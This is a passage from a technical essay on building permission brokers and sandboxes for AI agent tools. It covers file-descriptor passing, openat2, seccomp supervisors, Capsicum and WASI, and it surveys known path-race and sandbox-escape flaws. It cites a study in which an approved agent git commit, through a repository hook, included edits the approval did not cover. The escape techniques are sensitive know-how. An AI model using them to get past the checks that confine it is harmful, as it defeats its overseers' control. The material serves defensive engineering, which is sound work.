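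sudo made the unsafe mistake. From version 1.8.7, an administrator could list the hash of a permitted command, and the documentation recommended this for cases where the user could write to the command or its folder. Milburn (2015), in *race condition checking digests/checksums in sudoers*, reported that sudo checked the hash while it was matching its rules and later made a separate call to execute the program. NVD's *CVE-2015-8239 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that a user could replace the command in between.

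A warning that CentOS added to its copy of the sudo manual mentions two ways to do this, which correspond to the two cases of the deployment script. A user with write access to the command's folder can put a new file under the old name, and a user with write access to the command itself can edit it in place.

In more recent sudo code, such as Debian's *match_digest.c*, the function that compares hashes receives an open descriptor. If a program hashes and executes a file through the same descriptor, a rename in between has no effect, but an in-place edit still does, because execution reads the file again. Rechecking the hash just before execution only shortens the interval in which an edit can go undetected. For scripts, even that check may be too early, since many shells read a script piece by piece while they run it.

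### Names that the script looks up when it runs

Suppose the broker runs exactly the bytes the reviewer approved. The first line of deploy.sh names the shell that interprets it. The script then reads the test server's address from deploy.conf, starts an upload program that the shell finds on its search path, and runs Python code that imports modules from the project folder. Anyone who can edit deploy.conf can send the upload to the public server without changing the script or its arguments.

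Compiled programs have the same problem. As Anderson and colleagues explain, most of them depend on shared libraries, which the run-time linker finds and loads at start-up. The program file identifies the linker by a path, and the linker looks up the libraries by name.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, measured how such a dependency can widen an approved action. Claude Code had permission to run one exact git commit command. The repository's pre-commit hook, a program that git runs automatically before a commit, added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the approval did not cover. There was no attacker, and the approved command had not changed. Wang built the repository to make this possible, so the rate does not show how often it happens in ordinary projects.

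Wang writes E(c, σ) for the effects of a call c when the environment is in state σ, which includes hooks, the search path and configuration. If Perm(c) is the set of effects that the approval permits, the call stays within its approval only if

E(c, σ) ⊆ Perm(c)

Wang also designed an approval token that records seven facts, including the tool, the arguments, the session and an expiry time. These facts describe the call and who may make it, but not σ. When Wang applied the token to the recorded runs, it stopped one agent from using another's approval, but for the commit with the hook, it changed the result in only one of the 20 runs.

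One remedy is to extend the approval to σ. For deploy.sh, the broker would fix the script, the shell, the upload program, the Python modules and deploy.conf, for example by recording a hash of each. Agents often lack even the simplest form of this protection. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined seven agent frameworks and found that permissions granted to a tool can persist after an update changes the tool's code. Comparing hashes would reveal such a change, but they point out that an integrity check cannot show whether the new code is malicious.

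The list of dependencies is also hard to complete. A script can compute a file name while it runs, for example from the date or a server's reply, so nobody can be sure of finding every dependency beforehand. Someone also has to decide whether the dependencies are acceptable, and every routine update to one of them needs a new approval.

Anderson and colleagues changed FreeBSD's linker so that a launching program can give it directory handles (descriptors) for the library folders instead of their paths. This holds fixed which folders the linker searches, but the libraries inside can still change if anyone can write to those folders.

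The other remedy is to confine the tool so that it can open only what the broker has given it. A missing dependency then makes the script fail instead of letting it open an unapproved file. Commey's work on git shows why a list of fixed dependencies may need this backstop. The broker overrides 14 git settings that could start other programs, but a repository can also define filters, which are programs that transform files, under any name. The broker cannot override a setting whose name it does not know in advance. A sandbox around git stops these filters by blocking programs outside git's own set of tools. When Commey removed the sandbox in a test, a filter from the repository ran.

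Confinement can also block legitimate work. Commey's sandbox does not let programs start other processes, so a build that needed to start one failed, and deploy.sh would fail in the same way when it tried to start its upload program. Some dependencies, such as the list of servers in use, need to be current. Holding an old copy of that list fixed would make the deployment wrong, so the reviewer has to approve where the list comes from, and the broker has to check the list it receives before the script acts on it.

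## Opening a file once and passing the descriptor

For a file, the handle is usually an open descriptor. Unix programs have long been able to pass descriptors to one another, so a broker that reads files for an agent needs only a few system calls. It is harder to keep the first lookup inside the folder the agent is allowed to use, and to deal with operations that Unix still performs by name.

### Five steps from path to descriptor

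Suppose an agent may read files in a project folder, and one of its tools asks for docs/report.txt. The broker talks to the tool over a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. On Linux, its code could look like this, with error handling left out:

```c
/* 1. At start-up, open the folder the agent may use. */
int root = open("/home/ana/project", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);

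/* 2. Resolve the requested path beneath that folder. */
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, root, requested, &how, sizeof(how));

/* 3. Inspect the open file. */
struct stat st;
fstat(fd, &st);
int ordinary = S_ISREG(st.st_mode) && st.st_nlink == 1;

/* 4. Apply the policy, and ask the user if it requires that.
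   5. Pass the descriptor to the tool. */
if (ordinary && approved(fd, &st))
    send_fd(tool_socket, fd);
close(fd);
```

In step 1, the broker resolves this path in the ordinary way, so the step should happen before any untrusted program runs. The resulting descriptor is a directory handle.

Only step 2 resolves the requested path. The O_NONBLOCK flag keeps the broker from waiting, possibly forever, if that path leads to a named pipe, a special file that connects two programs.

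In step 3, `fstat` takes the descriptor and reports the file's type, owner, size, inode number and number of hard links. The similar call `stat` takes a path, so using it here would reopen the gap. In the example, the broker refuses a file with several hard links because it doesn't know the file's other names.

Step 4 can take as long as the user needs because the tool has received nothing yet. However, the file's content can still change during this time unless the broker has made a protected copy.

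Step 5 needs a special kind of message. A descriptor's number means nothing in another process, so the broker can't simply send the number. It attaches the descriptor to a message as SCM_RIGHTS data, and the kernel adds an entry for the same open file to the tool's own table. This is a shortened version of a function in the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*:

```c
void send_fd(int sock, int fd) {
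    struct iovec io = { .iov_base = "x", .iov_len = 1 };
    union { char buf[CMSG_SPACE(sizeof(int))]; struct cmsghdr align; } u;
    struct msghdr msg = { .msg_iov = &io, .msg_iovlen = 1,
                          .msg_control = u.buf,
                          .msg_controllen = sizeof(u.buf) };
    struct cmsghdr *c = CMSG_FIRSTHDR(&msg);
    c->cmsg_level = SOL_SOCKET;
    c->cmsg_type  = SCM_RIGHTS;
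    c->cmsg_len   = CMSG_LEN(sizeof(int));
    memcpy(CMSG_DATA(c), &fd, sizeof(int));
    sendmsg(sock, &msg, 0);
}
```

The "x" is there because Linux requires at least one byte of ordinary data in the message. The tool can now read the report without permission to open it, so a developer can take that permission away.

The broker's descriptor and the tool's share one reading position. If the broker reads the whole report with `read` during step 4, the tool's first read will start at the end of the file and return no data. The broker should use `pread` instead, which doesn't move the position.

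### Why looking up a path is not atomic

When a program opens docs/report.txt, the kernel looks up each component of the path separately, so another process can rename a folder or add a symbolic link after the kernel finds docs and before it finds report.txt. Resolving the links first and checking the result doesn't prevent this, because the open call looks everything up again (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, Go blog).

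The component "..", which means the parent folder, causes a subtler problem because a folder's parent depends on where the folder is at that moment. Neil describes a race in which someone moves a folder while the kernel is partway through a path that goes down into the folder and back up. The kernel then resolves the ".." components from the folder's new location, which can lead out of the permitted area. Checking the path string beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the string stays the same when the folder moves.

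Using `openat2`, as in step 2, makes this race detectable, although the lookup still isn't atomic. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the call fails with the error EAGAIN if the kernel can't verify that a ".." stayed inside the folder. The broker may then retry, but it should give up after a few attempts, because a process that keeps moving folders could otherwise keep it retrying indefinitely.

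A lookup can also succeed and return a file that is no longer at the requested path. Suppose the kernel has just entered docs when another process moves that folder to archive/docs and puts a new docs in its place. The kernel then opens report.txt in the folder it had entered, which is now in the archive. This is harmless if the broker applies its rules to the file it opened, but it may not be if the broker checked only the requested path and its rules treat docs and archive differently.

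### Keeping the lookup inside the folder

`openat` is the basic call for opening a file relative to a directory descriptor, but it doesn't by itself confine access to that directory. According to Go's design proposal for safer file functions, it accepts absolute paths, relative paths that lead outside the directory, and symbolic links to anywhere.

A portable remedy is to walk the path one component at a time. The broker splits the path at the slashes, rejects absolute paths and any "..", and opens each folder relative to the one before:

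```c
int dir = dup(root);
for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
    int next = openat(dir, part[i],
                      O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY | O_NOFOLLOW | O_CLOEXEC);
    close(dir);
    dir = next;
}
int fd = openat(dir, part[n - 1],
                O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_NOFOLLOW | O_CLOEXEC);
```

O_NOFOLLOW makes a call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link, but it has no effect on earlier components. The path in each call here has only one component, so the flag covers the whole path.

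Commey's broker, which runs on macOS, uses a walk like this. To let ordinary links keep working, it resolves them first, applies its rules to the resulting path, and then walks that path. If someone has put a new link on the path since it was resolved, the walk fails. For reads, the broker also compares the inode number, as described earlier. Commey's guarantee still depends on nothing outside the system changing the project folder during a request, but a developer working in an editor might well change it.

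On Linux 5.6 and later, `openat2` can enforce restrictions on the whole path in one call. Three of its flags matter most here:

- **RESOLVE_BENEATH** refuses the request if any part of the lookup leaves the folder. It rejects absolute paths and absolute links, but follows relative links that stay inside.
- **RESOLVE_IN_ROOT** treats the folder as the root of the file system. A request for /etc/hosts opens etc/hosts inside the folder. This suits container software, where the folder holds a complete file system of its own. For an agent's project, an error is usually better than quietly opening a different file from the one the path normally means.
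- **RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS** refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path. It doesn't keep the lookup inside the folder, because absolute paths and ".." still work, so a broker has to combine it with RESOLVE_BENEATH.

The example in step 2 also sets RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS, which blocks magic links. These are entries, mostly in Linux's /proc folder, that lead straight to an object such as another process's open file, and they can lead out of a container. RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks them too, but the manual advises developers to set the separate flag because that behavior may change.

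`openat2` also returns an error for flags it doesn't recognise, whereas `openat` ignores them, so a broker gets an error if a protection it relies on is missing. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent to `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It replaced an earlier flag that was effectively insecure because of a bug.

Go has offered a similar service on several operating systems since version 1.24, through a type called os.Root:

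```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/project")
f, err := root.Open(requested)
info, err := f.Stat()
```

On Unix, os.Root keeps a descriptor for the folder and looks up each path with the `openat` family of calls. Its rules for links resemble those of RESOLVE_BENEATH.

| Method | Symbolic links | ".." | Absolute paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain openat | Follows them | Follows it, even out of the folder | Accepts them and ignores the folder |
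| openat walk with O_NOFOLLOW | Refuses them | The broker must refuse it | The broker must refuse them |
| openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH | Follows relative links that stay inside | Allows it inside the folder | Refuses them |
| openat2 with RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Follows them as if the folder were the root | Stops at the folder | Starts them at the folder |
| openat2 with RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS alone | Refuses them | Follows it, even out of the folder | Accepts them and ignores the folder |
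| Go's os.Root | Follows relative links that stay inside | Allows it inside the folder | Refuses them |

None of these methods detects hard links. They also cross mount points, where a different file system or a folder from elsewhere appears inside the project, unless a broker using `openat2` adds `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. Neil explains that `os.Root` allows such crossings because normally only an administrator can create a mount. According to the documentation in Go's source code, `os.Root` also permits device files and the special files in `/proc`. The inspection in step 3 would catch a device file, but opening some devices has an effect before the inspection can happen.

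Confining lookups to the project folder doesn't protect secrets inside it, such as the passwords many projects keep in a file called .env. If notes.txt is a link to .env, RESOLVE_BENEATH and os.Root will both open it, because the lookup never leaves the folder. A broker whose rules protect particular names has to refuse links, or apply its rules to the resolved path as Commey's does.

Go's own record shows how easily a mistake can slip into this kind of code. The project reported three flaws in os.Root in 2026:

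- In March, OSV's *GO-2026-4602* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reported that listing a folder could return information about a file outside the root, such as its size. The flaw didn't allow anyone to read or write that file.
- In April, OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) described a race in the function that changes a file's permissions. The function told Linux not to follow links, but the system call it used silently ignored that instruction.
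- In July, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) disclosed that a slash at the end of a path could make os.Root follow a final link out of the folder. Versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fixed this.

The July flaw is the most serious for a broker because it affected the ordinary operation of opening a file. Developers are still better off using a maintained library than writing their own path walk, which would have to handle the same cases. They do need to keep the library up to date.

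### Creating and replacing files

When an agent asks to create a file, there is no object to inspect yet. The approval has to cover a folder and a name inside it. The broker opens the folder, keeps the descriptor while the user decides, and then creates the file:

```c
int fd = openat(dir, name, O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_EXCL | O_CLOEXEC, 0600);
```

When the broker opens a file with both O_CREAT and O_EXCL, the kernel either creates a new file or fails if anything, even a symbolic link, already has that name. Without O_EXCL, the broker could write to an existing file that the user never agreed to change.

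If the file already exists, the broker should open it without emptying it, inspect it, get approval, and only then rewrite it through the descriptor. Programs commonly empty a file as they open it for writing, as Go's `Create` function does. If the broker did this in step 2, the old text would be gone before the user saw the request. Writing through the descriptor ensures that the write reaches the approved file, but another program may read a half-written version, and a crash could leave the file incomplete.

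A broker can avoid both problems by writing the new text to a temporary file and renaming it over the old one, as many editors do. Commey's broker does this with `renameat`, which takes directory descriptors along with the names. Other programs see either the old text or the new text. If the target name has become a symbolic link, the rename replaces the link and leaves the file it points to unchanged. A hard-linked file also stays unchanged under its other names, whereas rewriting it in place would change it under all of them.

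However, a rename replaces whichever file has the name at that moment. If a developer saves a newer report.txt after the user approves the agent's version, the rename discards the developer's work. Comparing inode numbers just before the rename shortens the time in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it. On Linux, the broker could instead exchange the two files in one step, check the one it displaced, and swap them back if that isn't the one the user agreed to replace. No text is lost, but other programs may briefly read the wrong version. Deleting a file has a similar problem, since `unlinkat` takes a folder's descriptor and a name.

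It is also risky for a broker to create symbolic links for an agent, because the os.Root function that makes them doesn't check where they point. os.Root itself won't follow a link that leads outside the folder, but an editor or a shell command will.

### Opening files for programs that call open themselves

A tool written for the broker can request descriptors from it, but compilers, test runners and most other programs call `open` directly. To control them without rewriting them, a developer has to intercept their system calls, and research from the 2000s shows that the obvious way to do this is unsafe.

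A system call wrapper checks a program's call just before the kernel carries it out. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that programs could defeat such checks. When a program calls `open`, it gives the kernel the memory address of the path. The wrapper copies the string from that address and checks it, and the kernel then makes its own copy. Another thread of the program can change the string between the two copies, which Watson calls a syntactic race. In a semantic race, the string stays the same but its meaning changes, as when someone re-points a link.

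Watson found flaws of this kind in 16 of the 23 wrappers supplied with the GSWTK toolkit, and also exploited Systrace and CerbNG. Some of the wrappers only kept logs, and attacks on those made the log show a different command from the one that ran. A broker that records requests for later review therefore needs to record what it actually did.

One developer tried to protect the string by making the memory holding it read-only during the call, but this can disrupt legitimate programs whose other threads keep data in the same area. Copying the string to a reserved area in each process doesn't help if the process has several threads, since they share its memory. Neither approach would stop a semantic race.

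Ostia, a sandbox built by Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), already avoided the second lookup. They contrast it with filtering sandboxes, in which a monitor allows or denies each call the program makes and the kernel then carries out the allowed calls. Their earlier filtering sandbox, J2, copied the path into the kernel before checking it. This stopped the program from rewriting the string, but the program could still change the file system before the kernel used the path.

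Ostia works in a different order:

1. A small addition to the kernel blocks every call by which the sandboxed program could directly obtain a file or a network connection.
2. A library inside the program turns each blocked call into a request to a trusted process, which acts as the broker.
3. The trusted process applies the policy, opens the file itself and returns the descriptor.
4. The program reads and writes through the descriptor without further checks.

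The program starts with practically no descriptors, so everything it can reach came through a checked request or from a parent process under the same restrictions. Only acquiring a descriptor requires a check, so reading and writing stay fast. The kernel addition took about 200 lines of code. Hostile code could alter the library in memory, but that wouldn't give the program direct access, because the kernel would still block direct calls.

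Linux now has parts of this built in. Its seccomp feature filters a program's system calls and can suspend a call while it notifies another process, called the supervisor. The supervisor reads the path from the suspended program's memory and can respond in two ways.

The supervisor can tell the kernel to continue with the program's own call. The kernel then reads the path again, and an attacker may have rewritten it since the supervisor read it (Watson's syntactic race). According to the manual, developers should therefore not use the notifications to implement a security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only if some other protection would block the altered call.

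The supervisor can instead open the file itself. Since Linux 5.9, an operation called ADDFD has let it install the resulting descriptor directly in the program's table:

```c
/* path is the supervisor's private copy of the requested string. */
int fd = open_and_approve(root, path);      /* steps 2 to 4 above */

struct seccomp_notif_addfd add = {
    .id          = req->id,
    .flags       = SECCOMP_ADDFD_FLAG_SEND,
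    .srcfd       = fd,
    .newfd_flags = O_CLOEXEC
};
ioctl(notify_fd, SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_ADDFD, &add);
close(fd);
```

The program's call to `open` returns as if the kernel had carried it out. The SEND flag, available since Linux 5.14, installs the descriptor and completes the call in one step. Without it, a signal could interrupt the call after the descriptor is installed but before `open` returns it, leaving the program with an open descriptor it never received.

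A broker that always responds this way avoids the race behind the manual's warning, since the kernel never uses the program's string. It still needs a separate rule in the kernel that stops the program from opening files in other ways. For example, a program can submit a request to open a file through Linux's io_uring interface, and that request doesn't pass through the seccomp filter as a separate system call.

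Two details are easy to get wrong. First, a signal can interrupt the program's call while the supervisor is still reading the path, and the program may then reuse that memory. After each read, the supervisor has to confirm that the call is still pending before it uses what it read. Second, a relative path depends on a folder, which the program may identify by a descriptor number from its own table. The manual's sample code passes that number to the supervisor's `openat`, where it could refer to a different folder or to nothing. A real broker has to find out which folder the number refers to in the program's table, or interpret every path relative to the project folder.

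*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about xv6, a teaching kernel. The theorem implies that any program run in the kernel's sandbox can modify files only through descriptors it inherited. The proof doesn't cover information leaks between processes, and xv6 has only 6,657 lines of code, so it is little evidence about whether Linux enforces its own restrictions correctly.

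### Operations that still depend on names or numbers

A file with several hard links has several names, and a descriptor doesn't show which one the policy should apply to. `openat2` can't block hard links because they don't redirect path lookup. The code above rejects files with several hard links, while Commey's broker requires approval before reading them. Some package managers use hard links to save space, so requiring approval can produce many prompts in an ordinary project.

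Linux's traditional `mount` call, which makes a file system or folder appear at another place in the folder tree, accepts only paths for the source and destination. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026), a study of races in container software, describes a resulting flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. runc checked a destination path and then passed it to `mount`, which looked it up again. An attacker who changed the path between the two lookups could expose the host's files inside a container.

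One workaround uses /proc/self/fd, a folder in which Linux lists a process's open descriptors. The path /proc/self/fd/7 leads to whatever descriptor 7 refers to. crun, another program for starting containers, opens the destination with RESOLVE_IN_ROOT and then mounts onto the descriptor's path in this folder. The newer Linux calls `open_tree` and `move_mount` accept descriptors, so they don't need the workaround.

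The same technique helps with ordinary programs that expect a file name. A broker can start a text converter with the approved report already open as descriptor 7 and pass it /proc/self/fd/7 as the file name. However, opening that path creates a new descriptor that may have different permissions, so a tool given a read-only descriptor may be able to reopen the file for writing if its user account allows that. Capsicum's rights and the sandboxes built around them address this problem.

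When neither a descriptor nor the workaround is available, Naeem and Henry accept either resolving the path again under the same policy or rejecting the request. Resolving it again is enough if the policy permits anything in the project folder, but not if a person approved one particular file, because a different file in the same folder would also pass.

filepath-securejoin, a Go library for handling paths inside containers, originally checked a path and returned it as a string. Naeem and Henry point out that an attacker can change the folders on that path before the caller uses it. The library's newer functions return an open file instead. A broker that holds a descriptor can still make the same mistake if it gets the file's current path from Linux and opens that path again. The path is useful in an approval dialog, but reopening it loses the protection of the earlier lookup.

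Unix identifies processes by number and reuses the numbers of processes that have ended. If a user approves stopping process 4182, that process may end and its number may be reassigned before the broker acts. The seccomp manual describes a similar case, in which a supervisor opens the memory of a suspended program by number and gets another program's memory. The remedy is to open the memory first and then confirm that the original call is still pending. If it is, the number can't have been reused before the memory was opened.

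Linux also offers a handle for this purpose, the pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one process. A broker can request one when it starts a tool and later use it to stop the tool. If the tool has already ended, the attempt to stop it fails and no other process is affected. Getting a pidfd from an existing process number is another lookup, so it is safe only while the number can't have been reused. Stopping a shell through its pidfd may also leave the command that the shell started still running, because the pidfd refers only to the shell.

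## Running tools that cannot use global names: Capsicum and WASI

A tool that receives a descriptor still has all its ambient authority. For example, if a converter that turns report.txt into plain text has a parser bug, an attacker could use a malicious report to take control of the converter and open the private file by its path. A tool without bugs can also bypass the broker by, say, reading a settings file at a path its developer chose.

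The descriptor therefore limits the tool only if the tool cannot use paths or other global names. Capsicum imposes this restriction on ordinary Unix programs through the FreeBSD kernel. WASI does the same for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format run by a program called a runtime.

### Entering capability mode

A global namespace is a set of names that any process can use to refer to objects. File paths form one. Watson and colleagues also list process numbers, network addresses, system settings and the names of shared memory areas, among others. A process loses access to these namespaces when it calls `cap_enter`, which puts it into capability mode. According to the FreeBSD manual page *CAPSICUM(4)*, the process can then use only rights that it holds through descriptors and memory mappings. It can never leave capability mode, and any child processes it creates start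 in the same mode.

The converter could prepare itself like this, with error handling left out:

```c
/* file: the approved report, already open. */
close_other_descriptors(file);          /* 1. Keep only what it needs. */

cap_rights_t rights;                    /* 2. Narrow the descriptor. */
cap_rights_init(&rights, CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK, CAP_FSTAT);
cap_rights_limit(file, &rights);

cap_enter();                            /* 3. Give up global names. */
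convert(file);                          /* 4. Parse the untrusted report. */
```

The developer has to write the code for step 1, because `cap_enter` leaves every open descriptor usable. When Watson and colleagues put tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, into capability mode, they found that it could still read the user's key presses through the terminal. Error handling also matters, because if step 3 fails and the program carries on, it parses the report with all of its original access.

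`openat` still works in capability mode if the process holds a descriptor for a folder. For example, a process with a descriptor for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7`, but the kernel refuses `../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd`.

The kernel applies this rule in the function that resolves all paths, not in a separate filter that inspects each system call. A filter can easily miss a lookup. For example, `fexecve` runs a program from a descriptor, but the kernel still looks up the program's linker by path. Checking inside the lookup function also avoids the race that Watson found in system call wrappers, where another thread could change a string after the wrapper had checked it.

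Processes need handles too, because a process in capability mode cannot stop another process by its process ID. FreeBSD's `pdfork` creates a child process and returns a descriptor for it, much like Linux's pidfd. Watson and colleagues designed it so that closing this descriptor also ends the child.

### Rights that can only shrink

An ordinary read-only descriptor prevents a program from changing the file's data, but not from changing its permissions with `fchmod`. Unix decides whether to allow a permission change by checking who owns the file. If the converter runs under the account that owns report.txt, it could use its read-only descriptor to let every account on the computer write to the report.

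Capsicum's list of rights for each descriptor prevents this. A newly opened file starts with all rights, according to CheriBSD's *Capability rights*, a manual page from a FreeBSD variant for processors with built-in capability support. After step 2 above, the converter can read the report, move around in it and check details such as its size, but a call to `fchmod` fails because the descriptor lacks the CAP_FCHMOD right.

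The kernel checks rights in the function that turns a descriptor number into the object it refers to. Watson and colleagues changed this function so that all kernel code that calls it must specify the rights it requires. The compiler then reported any code they had forgotten to update.

A file opened through a folder's descriptor inherits the folder's rights. If R(x) is the set of rights on descriptor x, then

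R(file) ⊆ R(folder)

so a tool whose folder descriptor lacks the right to write cannot open anything in that folder for writing. The drawback is that the same rights apply to every file in the folder. A compiler that should read source files and write finished programs needs two folders with different rights.

A tool that holds two folders may be able to combine their rights. CheriBSD's manual warns that a process could move a file from a folder where it may not read files to one where it may, and read it there. Creating a hard link to the file in the second folder has the same effect. The tool can then do more with the file, even though each descriptor's rights can only shrink. A broker can prevent this by removing the rights to link and rename files out of a folder before it passes the folder's descriptor to the tool.

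The 2010 version of Capsicum banned all lookups containing ".." because two cooperating sandboxes, or a single sandbox with two folder descriptors, could rearrange folders during a lookup and escape. Belousov (2016), in *svn commit*, relaxed the ban. The kernel now records the folders it passes through and allows ".." only if it leads back to one of them. FreeBSD initially left this feature off. The feature also excluded network file systems, because a remote server could help a local process escape. FreeBSD's *Enable lookup_cap_dotdot and lookup_cap_dotdot_nonlocal* later enabled ".." lookups on both local and network file systems, so protection on a network file system may depend on whether the server is trustworthy.

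### The cost of adapting four programs

Watson and colleagues adapted four existing programs for their 2010 paper:

| Program | Code changed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Two lines to enter capability mode, about ten with narrower rights | Host name lookups stopped working |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address for the computer | Two lines | The program kept broad rights over a network socket and the system log |
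| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines, or about 16% more code | A setting failed to reach the sandboxed part |
| Chromium, a web browser | About 100 lines | None reported, but Chromium already ran web pages in separate, restricted processes |

tcpdump's host name lookups failed because a library waited until the first lookup to open its settings file, by which time the program was in capability mode. Many agent tools would have this problem. A Python tool that imports a module only when it needs it, for example, would fail at that point.

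The gzip problem was harder to notice because the program reported no error. The sandboxed version ran faster than the original, which surprised the researchers until they discovered that the sandbox was not receiving the user's chosen compression level.

Chromium used a different sandbox on each system, which allows a rough comparison of how much code each one needed. The Windows sandbox took about 22,000 lines, the Linux seccomp sandbox about 11,000, and the Capsicum sandbox 100. Capsicum's own developers reported these counts, and the Capsicum version relied on years of earlier work to divide the browser into processes.

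Capsicum's overhead was small. On a 2010 test machine, narrowing a descriptor's rights added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation on it, or 4% to 10% for the calls tested. Entering capability mode took 1.2 microseconds. Sandboxed gzip needed an extra 2.4 milliseconds per run, whatever the file's size. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model, so the main burden is the developer's time. Watson and colleagues call programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches.

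Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0, and the manual for version 15.1 still documents it. FreeBSD's libcasper library lets a sandboxed program ask a helper for services such as opening a network connection. Running an unmodified program in capability mode from the start remains difficult. A proof-of-concept patch on FreeBSD's code review site would restore ordinary path lookups, but relative to folders that the launching process chose. The standard Linux kernel does not include Capsicum.

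### WASI: programs that start with nothing

A WebAssembly program cannot access the operating system directly. It can only compute on its own memory and call functions supplied by the host, which is the software running it. WASI's *Security* page describes a standard set of these functions, including ones for files, networking and clocks, and explains that a program can use only what the host grants.

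A WASI program refers to an open file by a number, and as with Unix file descriptors, making up a number gives it no new access. *Additional background on Capabilities*, in the documentation for the widely used Wasmtime runtime, explains that the capabilities themselves are in a table the program can't reach.

Recent versions of WASI extend this to any kind of object through the Component Model, a standard for combining WebAssembly programs. A program in this format is called a component, and each running component has its own table of handles. When one component passes a handle to another, the runtime adds an entry to the receiver's table, as the Unix kernel does when a process passes a descriptor.

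A host can grant access by passing in handles while the program runs, or by choosing which functions to connect when it loads the program. Functions connected at load time are link-time capabilities. A component has to list the functions it needs as imports, so a broker can inspect the list before running any of its code. If the component does not import the file functions, it cannot open files. The import list does not show which handles the host will pass in later, so the broker has to check those separately.

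The three versions of WASI grant access differently:

| Version | How the host grants access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | It opens folders before the program starts and passes their descriptors, called preopens | Legacy, but supported by the most runtimes |
| 0.2, January 2024 | It connects each import, such as files or networking, separately | Stable, superseded by 0.3 |
| 0.3, June 2026 | As in 0.2, but network access applies to the whole component | Current |

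WASI's *Releases* page reports that Wasmtime runs 0.3 components by default from version 46, while most tools for building components still target 0.2. Version 0.3 was mainly meant to let components wait for slow operations without blocking each other. It also removed the network handle that code in 0.2 had to present to open a connection. This makes programs simpler to write, but it weakens capability discipline inside a component because all of its code shares the same network access. A developer who wants to keep one library off the network has to put it in its own component.

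### Looking up a path while other programs rename files

WASI's file functions take a folder handle and a relative path. The runtime has to keep the lookup inside that folder even if other programs are renaming files there. WASI's description of path resolution gives a method that needs only basic system calls, and, unlike the simple walk shown earlier, it permits links and "..":

1. Split the path into components and start at the folder the program supplied.
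2. Open the next component relative to the current folder, with a flag that makes the call fail if the component is a symbolic link.
3. If it is a link, read the link's text and put its components at the front of the list. Refuse the request if the text is an absolute path.
4. If the component is "..", return to the folder opened just before the current one. Refuse the request if that would go above the starting folder.
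5. Repeat until no components remain.

Step 4 avoids the ".." race that Neil described because the runtime goes back to a folder it already has open and never has the operating system look up a folder's parent.

Someone can also replace the link after step 2 fails to open it but before step 3 reads its text. The runtime applies the same rules to whatever text it gets, so the lookup still cannot escape. However, it may end at a different file, which the method does not try to prevent.

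WASI refuses a path that leaves the folder and then comes back in, since the result would reveal whether folders outside exist. It lets programs create symbolic links that lead outside if the link's target is written as a relative path, and it checks where a link leads only when a program in the sandbox follows it. As with os.Root, an editor or shell outside the sandbox will follow such a link.

A harness written in Rust can use the same lookup rules without WebAssembly through the cap-std library. The library uses `openat2` on Linux where it is available and a comparable call on Windows.

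### Errors in the runtimes' checks

WASI's security page argues that its sandboxing is stronger than typical process isolation, because the limits apply regardless of what the host process may do. This holds only as long as the runtime's own code is correct. A runtime is normally an ordinary process with the user's full access, and it has to refuse every forbidden request itself. Several runtimes have failed to do so:

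- GitLab's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024) describes a flaw in the Wasmer runtime that let programs follow a symbolic link out of a folder they had received.
- RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*, a 2026 entry in a database of flaws in Rust software, gives a Wasmtime flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. A slash at the end of a path also caused the most serious of the os.Root flaws.
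- NVD's *CVE-2026-47261 Detail* reports that Wasmtime did not count emptying a file as writing to it, so a program with read-only access could erase a file's contents.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-58494* covers hard links and renames in Wasmtime. The runtime compared the permissions on the two folders but not those on their files, so a program could overwrite files that it had permission only to read.
- On Windows, cap-std failed to recognise some unusual spellings of device names, as RustSec reports, and a path could reach printers and other devices. Version 3.4.1 fixed this.

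The last Wasmtime flaw closely resembles the problem that CheriBSD's manual warns about. WASI's first version had also copied Capsicum's detailed rights on every descriptor. An early draft of the next version removed these rights, on the grounds that they matched no feature of Unix or Windows and that this had created ambiguity. Wasmtime has its own read and write permissions for preopened folders, and both permission flaws were in the code that enforces them.

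Abbadini, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *POSTER*, argue that it makes little sense for each runtime to reimplement these checks. They moved the checks into the Linux kernel using eBPF, a way of running small programs inside it. Their version also accepts rules for single files, whereas the runtimes they examined grant access to whole folders. In tests with ten small utilities, it slowed the WasmEdge runtime by 0.1% to 6% and Wasmtime by 0.3% to 14%. The 14% slowdown added two milliseconds to a program that normally took 14 milliseconds. A kernel check would probably have contained some of the flaws above, because it applies even when the runtime has a bug.

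### A handle for the folder or for the file

Suppose the project folder contains report.txt and .env, a file of passwords. The user approves reading report.txt. The broker runs the converter in capability mode and has to choose what to give it. In the first version, it passes a handle for the folder:

1. The broker opens report.txt, inspects it and gets the user's approval.
2. It gives the converter a read-only handle for the project folder, along with the name "report.txt".
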